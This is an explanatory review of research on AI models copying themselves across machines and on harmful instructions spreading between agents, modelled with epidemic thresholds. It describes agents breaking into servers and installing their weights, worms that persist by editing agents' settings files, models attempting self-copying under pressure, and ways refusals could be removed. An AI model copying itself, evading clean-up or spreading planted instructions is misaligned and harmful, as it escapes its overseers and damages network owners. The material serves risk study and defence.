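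### Copies that help one another

Another of Cadotte's counterexamples has two lineages that each decline alone but grow together. One might supply stolen credentials and the other computing capacity. Cadotte simulated such a pair, starting with 256 agents in each lineage. An agent left 0.75 successors on average, plus up to 0.75 more if it met agents of the other lineage. Alone, each lineage shrank to about eight agents in twelve generations and grew in none of 32 runs. Together, both grew in all 32 runs, to about 5,000 agents each. When Cadotte kept the lineages together but removed the extra successors, neither ever grew, so the growth came from the help and not merely from the other lineage's presence.

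The total number of agents does not reliably predict whether such a pair of lineages will grow or die out. In the equations behind the simulation, a population that starts with 512 agents of one lineage and 26 of the other dies out, while one that starts with 256 and 64 grows. Defenders could make both lineages die out in the second case by removing 40 of the 64 agents in the smaller one.

Copies of a single type can help one another too. Crawley and Tanaka model agents that work together to break into machines, so larger groups succeed more often. A large group may therefore grow even if a small group of the same agents would shrink. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

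In the model, doubling the group multiplies its failure rate by 2 to the power −β, where β measures how much the agents gain from collaboration. The population at which growth begins is:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

Here N_ref is the size of the group that evaluators tested, p_ref is its success rate, and p_crit is the success rate at which additions balance losses. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time and would need 20 per cent to hold steady. With a β of 0.035, doubling the group removes about 2.4 per cent of its failures, but this is enough for a population above about 463 agents to grow, even though an evaluator who tested 16 would see only decline.

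If this is right, keeping numbers small matters more than the simple rule implies. Under the simple rule with an R of 2, removing a quarter of a large population only delays its growth. With a threshold of 463, removing a quarter of 600 copies leaves 450, and those decline as long as defenders keep doing what they were already doing. Raising the rate of loss by a quarter would lift the threshold to about 2,900. Cutting the channels through which copies share discoveries might also work, because two groups of 300 that can't communicate are each too small to grow. But the threshold falls as models improve. If the 16 agents succeeded 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, it would be about 90.

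The exact numbers are unreliable. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the agents did. Across that range, the threshold in the example varies from about 90 to 1,800. Each fit uses three data points, and writing an exploit is only part of establishing a new copy.

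The shape of the result also depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, one joint success lets every member add new agents, so a group of 1,000 gains ten times as much from it as a group of 100. If a success opened only a fixed number of machines, the gain per member would shrink as the group grew. The model also leaves out scarcity of machines and any tendency for larger groups to attract more attention. In a variant where coordination becomes a burden and agents can't avoid it by splitting up, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

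Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments, measure how success changes with population size, and re-estimate the threshold for each new model. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but has published multi-agent results on cybersecurity-related tasks for at most 16.

### Defences that take turns

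In the remaining counterexample, two defences each work on their own but fail when defenders alternate between them. Suppose copies on office computers spread by stealing payment details and renting servers, while copies on rented servers spread by breaking into office computers. Each copy makes two new copies if its route is open and none if it is blocked, then stops. Defenders can block only one route at a time. If they always block break-ins, a copy on an office computer makes two on rented servers, those make none, and the outbreak ends. Always blocking rentals also ends it.

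Suppose the defenders switch which route they block after every generation. They block break-ins while the copies are on office computers, so the copies rent servers. The defenders then block rentals, but by then the copies are on servers and can break into offices. The number of copies doubles each generation, so one copy becomes 1,024 after ten generations. If the defenders had blocked rentals first, the first copy would have left no successors.

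Cadotte also gives a less artificial version, in which copies of both kinds always leave at least a few successors of both kinds. Either defence alone keeps R at about 0.55, but switching between them every generation makes the population double each generation. Of 20 random schedules, each lasting 40 generations, four ended with more copies than they started with. Keeping each defence in place for at least two generations guarantees an eventual decline in this example. The danger comes from switching about as fast as the copies reproduce. If a generation takes an hour, switching weekly is slow enough, but if it takes ten days, switching weekly could be too fast.

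Cadotte proves that a more general safeguard limits the total expected harm from unauthorised copies, even when the rules of reproduction change. It requires weighting each kind of authorised agent so that, apart from new admissions, their weighted total shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each generation. The same weighting must work under every rule that could apply, including rules that descendants might inherit. Total admissions from outside must be finite, and there must be limits on how many chances to escape the agents have, how likely each is to succeed, and how much harm an escape adds.

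These demanding conditions imply that the authorised population eventually falls to zero, so the guarantee over unlimited time doesn't cover a company that keeps its agents running indefinitely. In one of Cadotte's examples, a service that starts with 100 agents has an expected total of at most 400 escape opportunities over its whole life. If the service admits even one new agent per generation, the expected harm grows without limit.

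The counterexamples need much less, since each only has to show that a failure is possible. They use fixed rates or fixed rules, an unlimited supply of hosts and, for selection, offspring that inherit their parent's type exactly. Cadotte doesn't estimate how likely such failures are in practice, and notes that current AI systems generally have only some of the features the theory requires. The guarantees cover only the ways of reproducing that a developer's model includes, and leaked weights and independently run copies can add others.

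## How well can AI models copy themselves onto other machines?

The worked example assumed that 4 per cent of attempts produce a running copy. In experiments since 2024, the rate has ranged from zero to 90 per cent, depending on the model and on how much of the work the researchers had already done for it.

### Testing the parts, then the whole

Researchers at Fudan University reported the first high rates of self-copying in late 2024. According to a forum post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B set up a running copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90 per cent. The copies only had to run on a separate filesystem, so the models didn't need to find, rent or break into another computer. The post also mentions gaps in the study's statistics. In a second Fudan study, a smaller Qwen model succeeded 70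 per cent of the time, but Air and colleagues point out that the researchers had again given it direct access to the target.

The UK AI Security Institute tested each part of self-copying separately. Its RepliBench tests, which Black, Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, consist of 86 tasks in 20 groups. They cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it there. Black's team judged that the five models they tested posed no credible threat yet, although the models managed many of the parts and were improving quickly. The team found that the models dealt well with cloud providers but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

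Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task groups, where a task counted as solved if any of ten tries worked. A model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of independent tries would pass such a test about half the time. R depends on how often a single try succeeds, which this score doesn't measure. A model must also complete the steps in sequence, and eight independent steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time will all succeed only 43 per cent of the time. AISI warned that passing every component test would not guarantee that a model could complete the whole process.

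Success on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to later figures that Air and colleagues cite. Nobody had yet shown a model completing the full sequence, including getting into a machine the researchers had not opened for it.

### Breaking in and copying the weights

In a study published in May 2026, Air and colleagues tested that sequence in more than 1,000 runs. In the main test, an agent had to get into a second, isolated environment on the same GPU server and leave a working model there. The target ran a deliberately vulnerable web application. The researchers gave the agent one prompt naming the target and did not intervene after that. Open-weight models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

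| Model | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 runs (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
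| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The researchers left out refusals because they wanted to measure ability. But a copy that refuses makes no further copies, which lowers R, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs. So the lower rate is the better guide to what an unmodified model would do with these prompts. An attacker could avoid many refusals by describing the task differently, or could train them out of an open-weight model, and would then get a rate closer to the higher one.

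Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, and none of that rise came from better hacking. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 both took full control of the target in every run they didn't refuse. Opus 4 then moved the weights in only 8 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 of 37, but only six of the copies responded. Opus 4.6 usually moved the weights and got the copy to respond. Setting up a large model on an unfamiliar machine is ordinary technical work that AI companies want their models to do well, so this ability will probably keep improving whether or not anyone is trying to build a self-copying agent. Every model in the table came out before May 2026, and current models may do better.

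With only 36 runs, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 65 to 90 per cent, but the gap between it and Opus 4 is much too large to be due to chance.

A population can grow only if the copies can make copies too. To test this, the researchers took machines that an agent had set up and pointed the new copies at different targets. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs in the first round, 9 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in the third. The later copies took control of their targets more often than the first agent did (94 and 96 per cent of the time, compared with 64), so the whole decline came from installing the next copy.

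They also started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada, with a single prompt and no further help. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the next to one in India. Each machine had a different weakness to find. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. Copies can therefore make further copies, but if every step had the 33 per cent success rate from the main test, three successes in a row would happen only about one time in 27.

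### Spreading through a network

Guan and colleagues' worm had to find its own targets in a network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Five of the 33 counted as GPU machines. The researchers released the worm from a single machine in 15 runs of seven days each. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, and sometimes did, they checked each machine directly instead of relying only on the worm's logs.

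The agent identified the target's weakness in 82 per cent of attempts and gained administrator access in 44 per cent. It then started a new agent on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. Between 32 and 39 per cent of attempts therefore led to a new agent, depending on whether the 44 per cent is a share of all attempts or only of those that identified the weakness. The worm reached 20.4 machines on average, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest line of descent averaged about five generations and reached seven in two runs.

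It got that far partly because when one copy failed against a machine, another could try a different approach. The copies also shared any passwords they found. If each attempt fails 65 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, a machine has only about a 12 per cent chance of withstanding five. The success rate per attempt therefore understates how many machines will be compromised within a week.

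The agent could also use information published after its model's training ended. The researchers planted flaws that became public in April and May 2026 on three more machines. With access to the public descriptions, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The number of infected machines at first rose roughly linearly, rather than exponentially as the simple epidemic model predicts, and then levelled off as the easy targets ran out. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show exponential growth. The agents also reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same machine, which would limit how many could work at once in a small network.

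The worm's harness helped it considerably. The model kept making errors when it tried to install the agent program on its own, so Guan and colleagues built tools that did most of the installation, and the model handled any problems. In the main runs, the agents also used a shared pool of GPUs, so the worm didn't have to set up its own language model to spread. In separate tests on machines with real GPUs, that setup succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU machine might spread more slowly than theirs did.

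### Copies on cheap devices

Most computers have no data-centre GPU, which greatly limits where copies of this kind can run. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether copies could run on internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

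The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it, slowly. The host of a copy like this is all 15 boxes together, so unplugging one may interrupt the copy unless it has a spare.

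The self-copying test used more convenient hardware, a simulated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. An agent on one computer had to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. So no model in the study was both small enough for the cheap devices and able to complete the whole sequence.

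Zhou and Freeman expect this to change soon. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small self-copying models "may be possible soon after". The forecast is for a simplified test, and a model that passes would still have to handle real devices, whose owners, networks and software vary much more.

The number of infected devices is expected to double every few days, which is slow for a worm. This is an estimate, because the researchers released nothing onto real devices. At three days per doubling, one infected device would still become about a thousand in a month, and there would be no central place to switch the copies off.

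A lineage's R may change over generations. Nolan describes a test in which each generation of small models could leave notes for the next. The first generation completed the setup task 45 per cent of the time, and later ones did so up to 84 per cent of the time. If the other factors stayed the same, that would nearly double R, so a lineage that began with an R of 0.6 could reach 1.1 if it lasted long enough. In Air and colleagues' chains, which had no such notes, later copies did worse than the first.

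### Weak targets and explicit instructions

Several outside experts think these results are weak evidence of what would happen on the open internet. In a post that Nolan quotes, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed." He objected that the models had instructions to spread, that they ran only because the researchers' software had started them, and that they could enter the target machines without a login.

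Air and colleagues' study drew similar criticism in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, said the agent carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He thought criminals with AI tools were a more realistic worry than a model moving around the internet by itself. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the agent "a worm with a planner attached", but thought the speed of improvement was new.

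The objection about instructions is a good one against treating these experiments as evidence that AI models want to escape, but Air and colleagues don't treat them that way. They distinguish the ability to copy from the tendency to try it, and say they measured only the ability. Evidence on the tendency is mixed. They report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, but that in a 2025 study more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test of this kind, in which an automated process keeps scaling down an agent's services to reclaim resources, giving the agent a reason to copy itself without being directly told to.

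Whether a model was told to copy itself matters less to the growth of a population than the critics suggest. A criminal who wanted a worm would tell it to spread. In the chain from Canada to India, each copy passed the original prompt on to the next, so one person's instruction was enough for all of them. Whether models ever copy themselves unasked affects how often a first copy appears, but later copies can follow the instruction passed to them.

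The weakness of the targets is the more serious problem, and Air and colleagues concede much of it. Each application had one easily exploited flaw, lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection that a real one would have, and stored login details in a way that real applications rarely do. Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle to self-copying in the wild. They didn't test that step. They reply that AI hacking skills are advancing anyway, and that their own contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. The Claude results support them on this, since Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never had difficulty breaking in.

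Guan and colleagues likewise call the density of vulnerable machines in their network artificial. They argue that the individual flaws are realistic, because the flaws come from public catalogues of weaknesses that attackers use and poorly maintained machines are common in company networks. They also left out any means of hiding the worm, which a real attacker would probably add.

The critics and the researchers disagree about how easily defenders would notice the copying. Live Science's experts expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would attract attention. Air and colleagues, whose largest model takes up about 119 gigabytes, answer that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Both could be right, because a transfer of that size would stand out in an accountant's office but pass for normal traffic in an AI data centre. A copy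 is also more likely to find the GPUs it needs in the data centre.

### From success rates to R

These experiments measure two of the quantities that make up R, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the time it takes to make a copy, both under favourable conditions. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded one time in three, and Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy. If every attempt took an hour and equally weak targets never ran out, a copy would start eight others a day, and R would be above one if copies survived for just over three hours. If only one machine in a thousand were that weak, and the copy still spent an hour on each machine, it would start a new copy once every 125 days and would have to survive at least that long on average for R to reach one.

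The real share of suitable machines could lie well outside that range, and none of these experiments measured it. They also didn't measure whether copies would survive, since nobody was trying to find or remove them. Guan and colleagues describe the victim in their study as a passive observer.

Researchers also can't work out R by counting offspring in the finished runs. Every copy except the first is the offspring of exactly one other, so any outbreak that begins with one copy and then stops will average just below one offspring per copy, whatever its R was at the start. In the Toronto network, for example, an average of 21.4 agents, including the first, produced 20.4 new ones, or 0.95 each. To measure survival, researchers would have to run the same worms against defenders who are looking for them.

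## How fast do harmful instructions spread from agent to agent?

Researchers have directly estimated R for harmful instructions that pass between agents, but nobody has yet measured it for models that copy themselves. Like mind viruses, these instructions spread only as text and don't change the models' weights.

### Counting who infected whom

In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each person in a simulated community has an AI assistant with a private memory, and the assistants can't message one another. Harmful instructions spread through files that people share for ordinary reasons. For example, one assistant reads a report that contains the instructions, stores them, and later adds them to a handover note, which a colleague's assistant reads. The instructions also include sending every new document to the attacker's server, which inserts a complete copy of the instructions into it.

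The largest tests had 30 assistants per community and lasted 51 to 55 time steps. The researchers planted three infected files in each of three communities and repeated the test with four models. Over these 12 runs, 318 of 360 assistants became infected. The researchers traced each infection to the last file from an infected source that the assistant had read. By the end of an outbreak, each infected assistant has infected just under one other on average, whatever R was at the start, so they separately counted the infections caused by assistants infected in the first 15 steps. In the table, a smaller k means more uneven spread.

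| Model | R, infected by step 15 (number of assistants) | R, infected in steps 16–30 | k | Median generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 (19) | 0.94 | Over 1,000 | 9 steps |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 (25) | 0.41 | 0.37 | 10 steps |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 (30) | 0.57 | 1.18 | 10 steps |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 (29) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 10 steps |
| All four | 1.66 (103) | – | 0.79 | 10 steps |

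There were so few early infections that a single assistant can shift the estimate of R. Kimi's early R was 2.1, but it would be about 1.4 without one assistant that infected 19 others. The small communities also limit R. Each model had only 90 assistants in all, so the 29 early cases in the DeepSeek runs could not have infected more than about three others each on average.

Of the infected assistants, 53 per cent infected nobody, while the 20 per cent that infected the most others caused 69 per cent of transmissions. Chance explains part of this. When each assistant infects just under one other on average, at least 40 per cent would infect nobody even if all were equally infectious. Readership also matters. The three assistants that infected the most others (19, 16 and 12) were each the most widely read in their run. In the Luna runs, no assistant infected more than three others.

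These estimates can't show whether such an outbreak would take off in a real office, because the researchers arranged the exchange of files so that outbreaks would "neither die out nor saturate trivially". With an R of 1.66 and a k of 0.79, a chain of infection that starts from one assistant should die out about 64 per cent of the time, and all three chains in a run should die out about a quarter of the time. Around three of the 12 runs should therefore have died out, but none did.

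The speed is just as artificial, because the generation time of about ten steps mostly reflects how often the schedule gave each assistant something to do. Ten steps would be a long working day if each step stood for an hour, or two working weeks if each stood for a day. The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two steps, because the rate at which people exchanged files limited the spread.

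### How readily agents take on instructions

Assistants in the study's smaller communities usually adopted the attacker's goal after reading an infected file. Luna did so in 69 per cent of cases and DeepSeek in every case. But only 18 to 55 per cent of the files that clean assistants read were infected, depending on the model, partly because infected assistants often left the instructions out of what they wrote. Dangerous goals, such as installing an attacker's access key, spread less well than harmless ones. With Luna, the instructions reached a fourth assistant in a row in 24 per cent of runs when the goal was harmless and 8 per cent when it was dangerous.

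Agents that talk to one another directly are also easy to infect. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm for the OpenClaw framework that gets an agent to add instructions to its own settings file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The agent then runs the attacker's command and passes the instructions on to others in its group chats. All three steps worked in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40 per cent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent with Minimax-M2.5. The most successful method, at 82 per cent, was to have the infected agent recommend a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace. Repeated attempts raised the success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54 per cent on the first try to 78 per cent within three.

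In both studies an attacker wrote the instructions. Wu and colleagues, who work at Tencent, ask how an outbreak might begin without an attacker. In their account, an agent goes astray by accident, others take up its plan, and some of them recover. An agent that would almost never think of a prohibited shortcut might still follow another agent that had already begun to take one.

RogueHandoff-20 is a benchmark of 20 tasks, such as releasing software or handling medical records. In each, an agent inherits a work history that ends with a harmful action prepared but not carried out, and its only new instruction is to continue. In the main comparison of four models, agents did harm in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks, 10 to 90 per cent of tasks where someone asked for the harm outright, and 40 to 95 per cent of tasks with the unsafe history. The prepared action seems to matter most. A DeepSeek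 model did harm in 85 per cent of tasks with the full history, but in none when the researchers cut the history off a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, though it often stalled instead of finishing the task safely.

A low accident rate gives limited protection when agents make many decisions. If one decision in 10,000 went wrong, a group of agents that made 10,000 independent decisions would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident. A test of 20 normal tasks per model is far too small to detect such a rate, and it could show no accidents even if the true rate were 14 per cent. The accident rate determines how often outbreaks start, but has no effect on R.

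Wu and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an autonomous cascade. They tested a single handover, using a history written for the test by a modified model, and left contact rates, recovery rates and R to future experiments. Their benchmark doesn't show whether recipients pass the plan on. If every recipient that acted on an unsafe history also passed it on, adoption rates of 40 to 95 per cent would bring R to one once a rogue agent handed its work to an average of between 1.05 and 2.5 others before it stopped.

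Papadopoulos and colleagues followed their mind viruses over many handovers and found that success depended heavily on where an agent stored the text. Agents that kept it in the file that defines their character infected 55 per cent of the agents they met, compared with 17 per cent for agents that kept it in another file. For the virus to keep spreading, an infected agent would need to meet about two others in the first case and about six in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the text on. The viruses also failed on a simulated social network, where other posts diluted the message and agents were more suspicious. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

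### How long an infection lasts

Zhang and colleagues project how their worm would spread among 40,000 agents that each meet five others per "interaction cycle". They multiply the five contacts by each model's success rate and call the result R0, getting 2.0 for Kimi and 4.2 for Minimax. This is the number of new infections each infected agent causes per cycle, whereas the standard R0 also multiplies by the number of cycles an infection lasts. If operators clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, and the standard R0 is 40 for Kimi and 84 for Minimax. If they clean half, an infection lasts two cycles on average, and the figures are 4 and 8.4.

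| | Kimi-K2.5 | Minimax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per cycle (the paper's "R0") | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Standard R0, 5% cleaned per cycle | 40 | 84 |
| Standard R0, 50% cleaned per cycle | 4 | 8.4 |
| The paper's threshold ratio, 5% cleaned | 21 | 32 |
| The same ratio, 50% cleaned | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Share of agents infected in the long run, 5% cleaned | 95% | 97% |
| Share of agents infected in the long run, 50% cleaned | 37% | 58% |

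The projection includes recovery through a separate ratio, which must exceed one for the worm to persist. This ratio is lower than the standard R0 because the equations treat spread as continuous, so newly infected agents start infecting others within the same cycle. If they instead waited until the next cycle, each agent would have to infect two others per cycle for the number of infected agents to triple. With continuous spread, a rate of only about 1.1 per cycle has the same effect.

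The headline figure leaves out how long infections last, so it is a poor guide to whether the worm would die out. The paper's equations imply that the Kimi worm, which triples each cycle before clean-up, would die out if operators cleaned more than two thirds of infected agents per cycle, although the paper treats any value above one as a guarantee of exponential spread. For Minimax the threshold is 81 per cent. A worm with a value of 0.63 could persist if infections lasted long enough. The paper's example of such a worm, with one contact per cycle, dies out when operators clean half of the infected agents per cycle, but would spread if they cleaned only 5 per cent.

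Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent clean-up alone can't prevent large-scale infection. That holds for the clean-up rates in their main projection, but those rates are assumptions, and the projection counts time in cycles, not hours. It also assumes that every contact is with a random member of the population. An R0 of 40 or 84 would be impossible if an agent kept meeting the same five others. That agent could infect at most five, however long its infection lasted, unless operators cleaned some and it infected them again.

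In another respect the projection is too low, because it counts an agent as infected only if it also runs the attacker's command. Agents can spread the instructions without running the command. Kimi agents passed the instructions on in 55 per cent of trials, including some in which they had blocked the command, so their number of new infections per cycle should be about 2.75.

Agents showed no sign of recovering by themselves. In all 90 of Zhang and colleagues' persistence tests, the instructions were still in the settings file after five restarts. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also kept almost everything they stored, so the paper's estimates of R describe untreated infections.

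Cleaning an agent may not end its influence if files still carry the harmful instructions. In one DeepSeek run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the run's 30 infections. In a GPT-OSS run, one line of infections stalled for 23 steps and then resumed. Epidemiologists face the same problem with cholera, where treating patients does little to stop an outbreak if the water stays contaminated. Defenders would have to clean the files as well as the agents, or a clean agent could pick the instructions up again from the next file it read.

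### From contagious text to self-copying models

Contagious text differs most from self-copying models in how it can be removed. An operator can cure an agent by deleting some text from a file, and the agent and its computer keep working. A company that runs many agents can do this for all of them at once. Developers can also block this route of infection in advance. When Zhang and colleagues turned on OpenClaw's sandbox, which discards changes to the settings file at the end of each session, their worm never succeeded. But the sandbox was off in all 50 active or backed-up configurations they examined on GitHub.

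The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also has a central weak point, the attacker's server. In a test without that server, using a smaller DeepSeek model, one planted file infected 21 per cent of assistants on average, and the instructions reached a second assistant in 30 per cent of runs. A model that copies its own weights to a stranger's computer doesn't need such a server, and no company can reset it remotely, so its infections could last much longer than those of an agent that someone else manages.

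Spreading by text is also much easier than copying a model, because the target agent is already running on its own model and hardware and only has to accept some instructions. However, a self-copying model can choose its targets more freely, since it can try any address on the internet, while an infected file reaches only the people who open it.

The rate of contact in these experiments is weak evidence about either kind of spread, because the researchers set the conditions. Depending on the experiment, they decided which agents read which files, assumed five contacts per cycle, supplied the unsafe work history, or put agents together in pairs. As a forecast for self-copying models, an R of 1.66 from such a setup is no better than the 2 in the worked example.

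The method of counting used for epidemics does carry over to AI agents. Guan and colleagues traced lines of descent in their worm experiment, so in principle they could count the offspring of the earliest copies separately and measure time in hours instead of scheduled steps. Their small network would still keep the count low.

The two kinds of spread could also combine. One version of Zhang and colleagues' worm makes the infected agent fetch new commands from the attacker's website every time it starts, and one of those commands could tell it to install a self-copying model. The model would reach a new machine without breaking in, and it would keep running even if someone deleted the worm's text from the agent's settings. After their viruses failed on the simulated social network, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a simpler combination, in which agents ran an installation script that overwrote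 the file defining their character. This version spread moderately well among agents that used Gemini 3 Flash.

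## What did earlier computer worms show about containment?

Nobody tried to remove the copies in the experiments with self-copying models, so the history of ordinary viruses and worms is the nearest real evidence of what happens when people try to stop self-copying software. Since the 1980s, these programs have spread among computers whose owners install patches, buy antivirus software and sometimes unplug the machine.

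### Why most viruses stayed rare

IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White first modelled computer viruses as epidemics on a directed network in 1991. Each computer was a point, with an arrow to every computer it could infect. Each arrow ran one way because one office may send programs to another and get none back.

As White, Kephart and Chess explain in *Computer Viruses* (1995), such models have the same threshold as the worked example: a virus can spread widely only if its birth rate exceeds its death rate. Because a cleaned machine can catch the virus again, a virus that takes hold spreads until births and deaths balance. In the simplest version, the share of infected machines then settles at:

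1 − death rate / birth rate

A virus with a birth rate five times its death rate would occupy 80 per cent of machines.

The IBM team studied real viruses by collecting reports from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. By 1995 there were thousands of viruses, but fewer than 10 per cent had ever turned up in a real incident. Ten viruses caused two thirds of the incidents in the latest year, and most of the hundred others appeared only once. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the rarity of most viruses partly to many of them being below the epidemic threshold.

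The successful viruses were harder to explain. In the simple model, a virus should either die out or infect almost every computer, unless its birth and death rates are nearly equal. According to *Fighting Computer Viruses*, by Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, real infections typically increased at a roughly steady rate for about a year, then levelled off at a small share of all computers. People exchanged disks mostly within small groups, so an infected machine soon ran out of new contacts. In simulations, this pattern slowed the growth and lowered the plateau, but not by enough to match the data. The very uneven networks that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani later studied are another possible explanation.

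### What made common viruses disappear

White and colleagues' data didn't support crediting antivirus software with the decline of several common viruses, although they developed such software themselves and would have liked that explanation. Even old versions of the software could detect all the common viruses, but only some of those viruses declined. The software did make a clear difference inside companies that also managed incidents centrally.

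Older viruses declined because computers had changed. The Brain virus spread through the floppy disks people used to start their PCs, and it faded once PCs started from hard disks. The Stoned virus depended on 5.25-inch disks and declined with them. The Jerusalem virus, one of the most common in 1990, caused five incidents in the monitored companies in 1994 and one in the first part of 1995. Viruses of its type often prevented Windows 3.1 from starting, so people had to repair the machine whether or not they knew it had a virus. Viruses that let Windows run normally became more common over the same years.

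A mass search for viruses in 1992 had only a temporary effect. Early that year, news stories warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on huge numbers of computers on 6 March. The disaster didn't happen, but so many people checked their machines that reports of viruses of all kinds reached a record. Virus reports then fell below their earlier level for a few months before rising again.

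### Code Red and Slammer

Viruses on floppy disks took months or years to become widespread, but worms spread far faster over the internet. Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001, and Slammer attacked its database software in 2003. Both picked internet addresses at random and tried to infect the machines there.

| | Code Red (July 2001) | Slammer (January 2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Time since Microsoft released a patch | 23 days | About six months |
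| Machines infected | About 359,000 in under 14 hours | At least 75,000, most of them within minutes |
| Doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Attempts per infected machine | About 11 a second | About 4,000 a second |
| What ended growth | Fewer open hosts, then a programmed stop | Congested networks, then a lack of open hosts |

The Code Red worm had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, but Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that it could send without waiting. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Its growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had filled so much of the network.

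Slammer's traffic was easy to recognise and used a network port that little else needed, so many administrators were able to block it within an hour, which was quick by human standards. But Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) point out in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the worm had by then infected almost every machine it could. The blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infected machines.

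Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 20 July because its author had programmed it to switch from spreading to attacking the White House website on the 20th of each month. Its growth was already slowing, but Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, conclude that it would otherwise have infected more machines. It started again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 addresses in a day. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, attribute the smaller size of this second outbreak to patching. Defenders therefore reduced the number of vulnerable machines, but they didn't end the growth in either outbreak.

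A small design fault slowed Code Red's spread for the first week. The original version gave every infected machine the same list of addresses to attack, so new copies kept trying machines that earlier copies had already tried. Someone then released an almost identical version that gave each machine a different list, and it infected 359,000 machines. An outbreak that seems weak at first may therefore become large after a single correction to the code.

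### How quickly networks would have to block a worm

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to work out what it would take to contain such worms. They compared blocking by address, in which networks ignore all traffic from machines known to be infected, with blocking by content, in which networks ignore any message that contains the worm's code.

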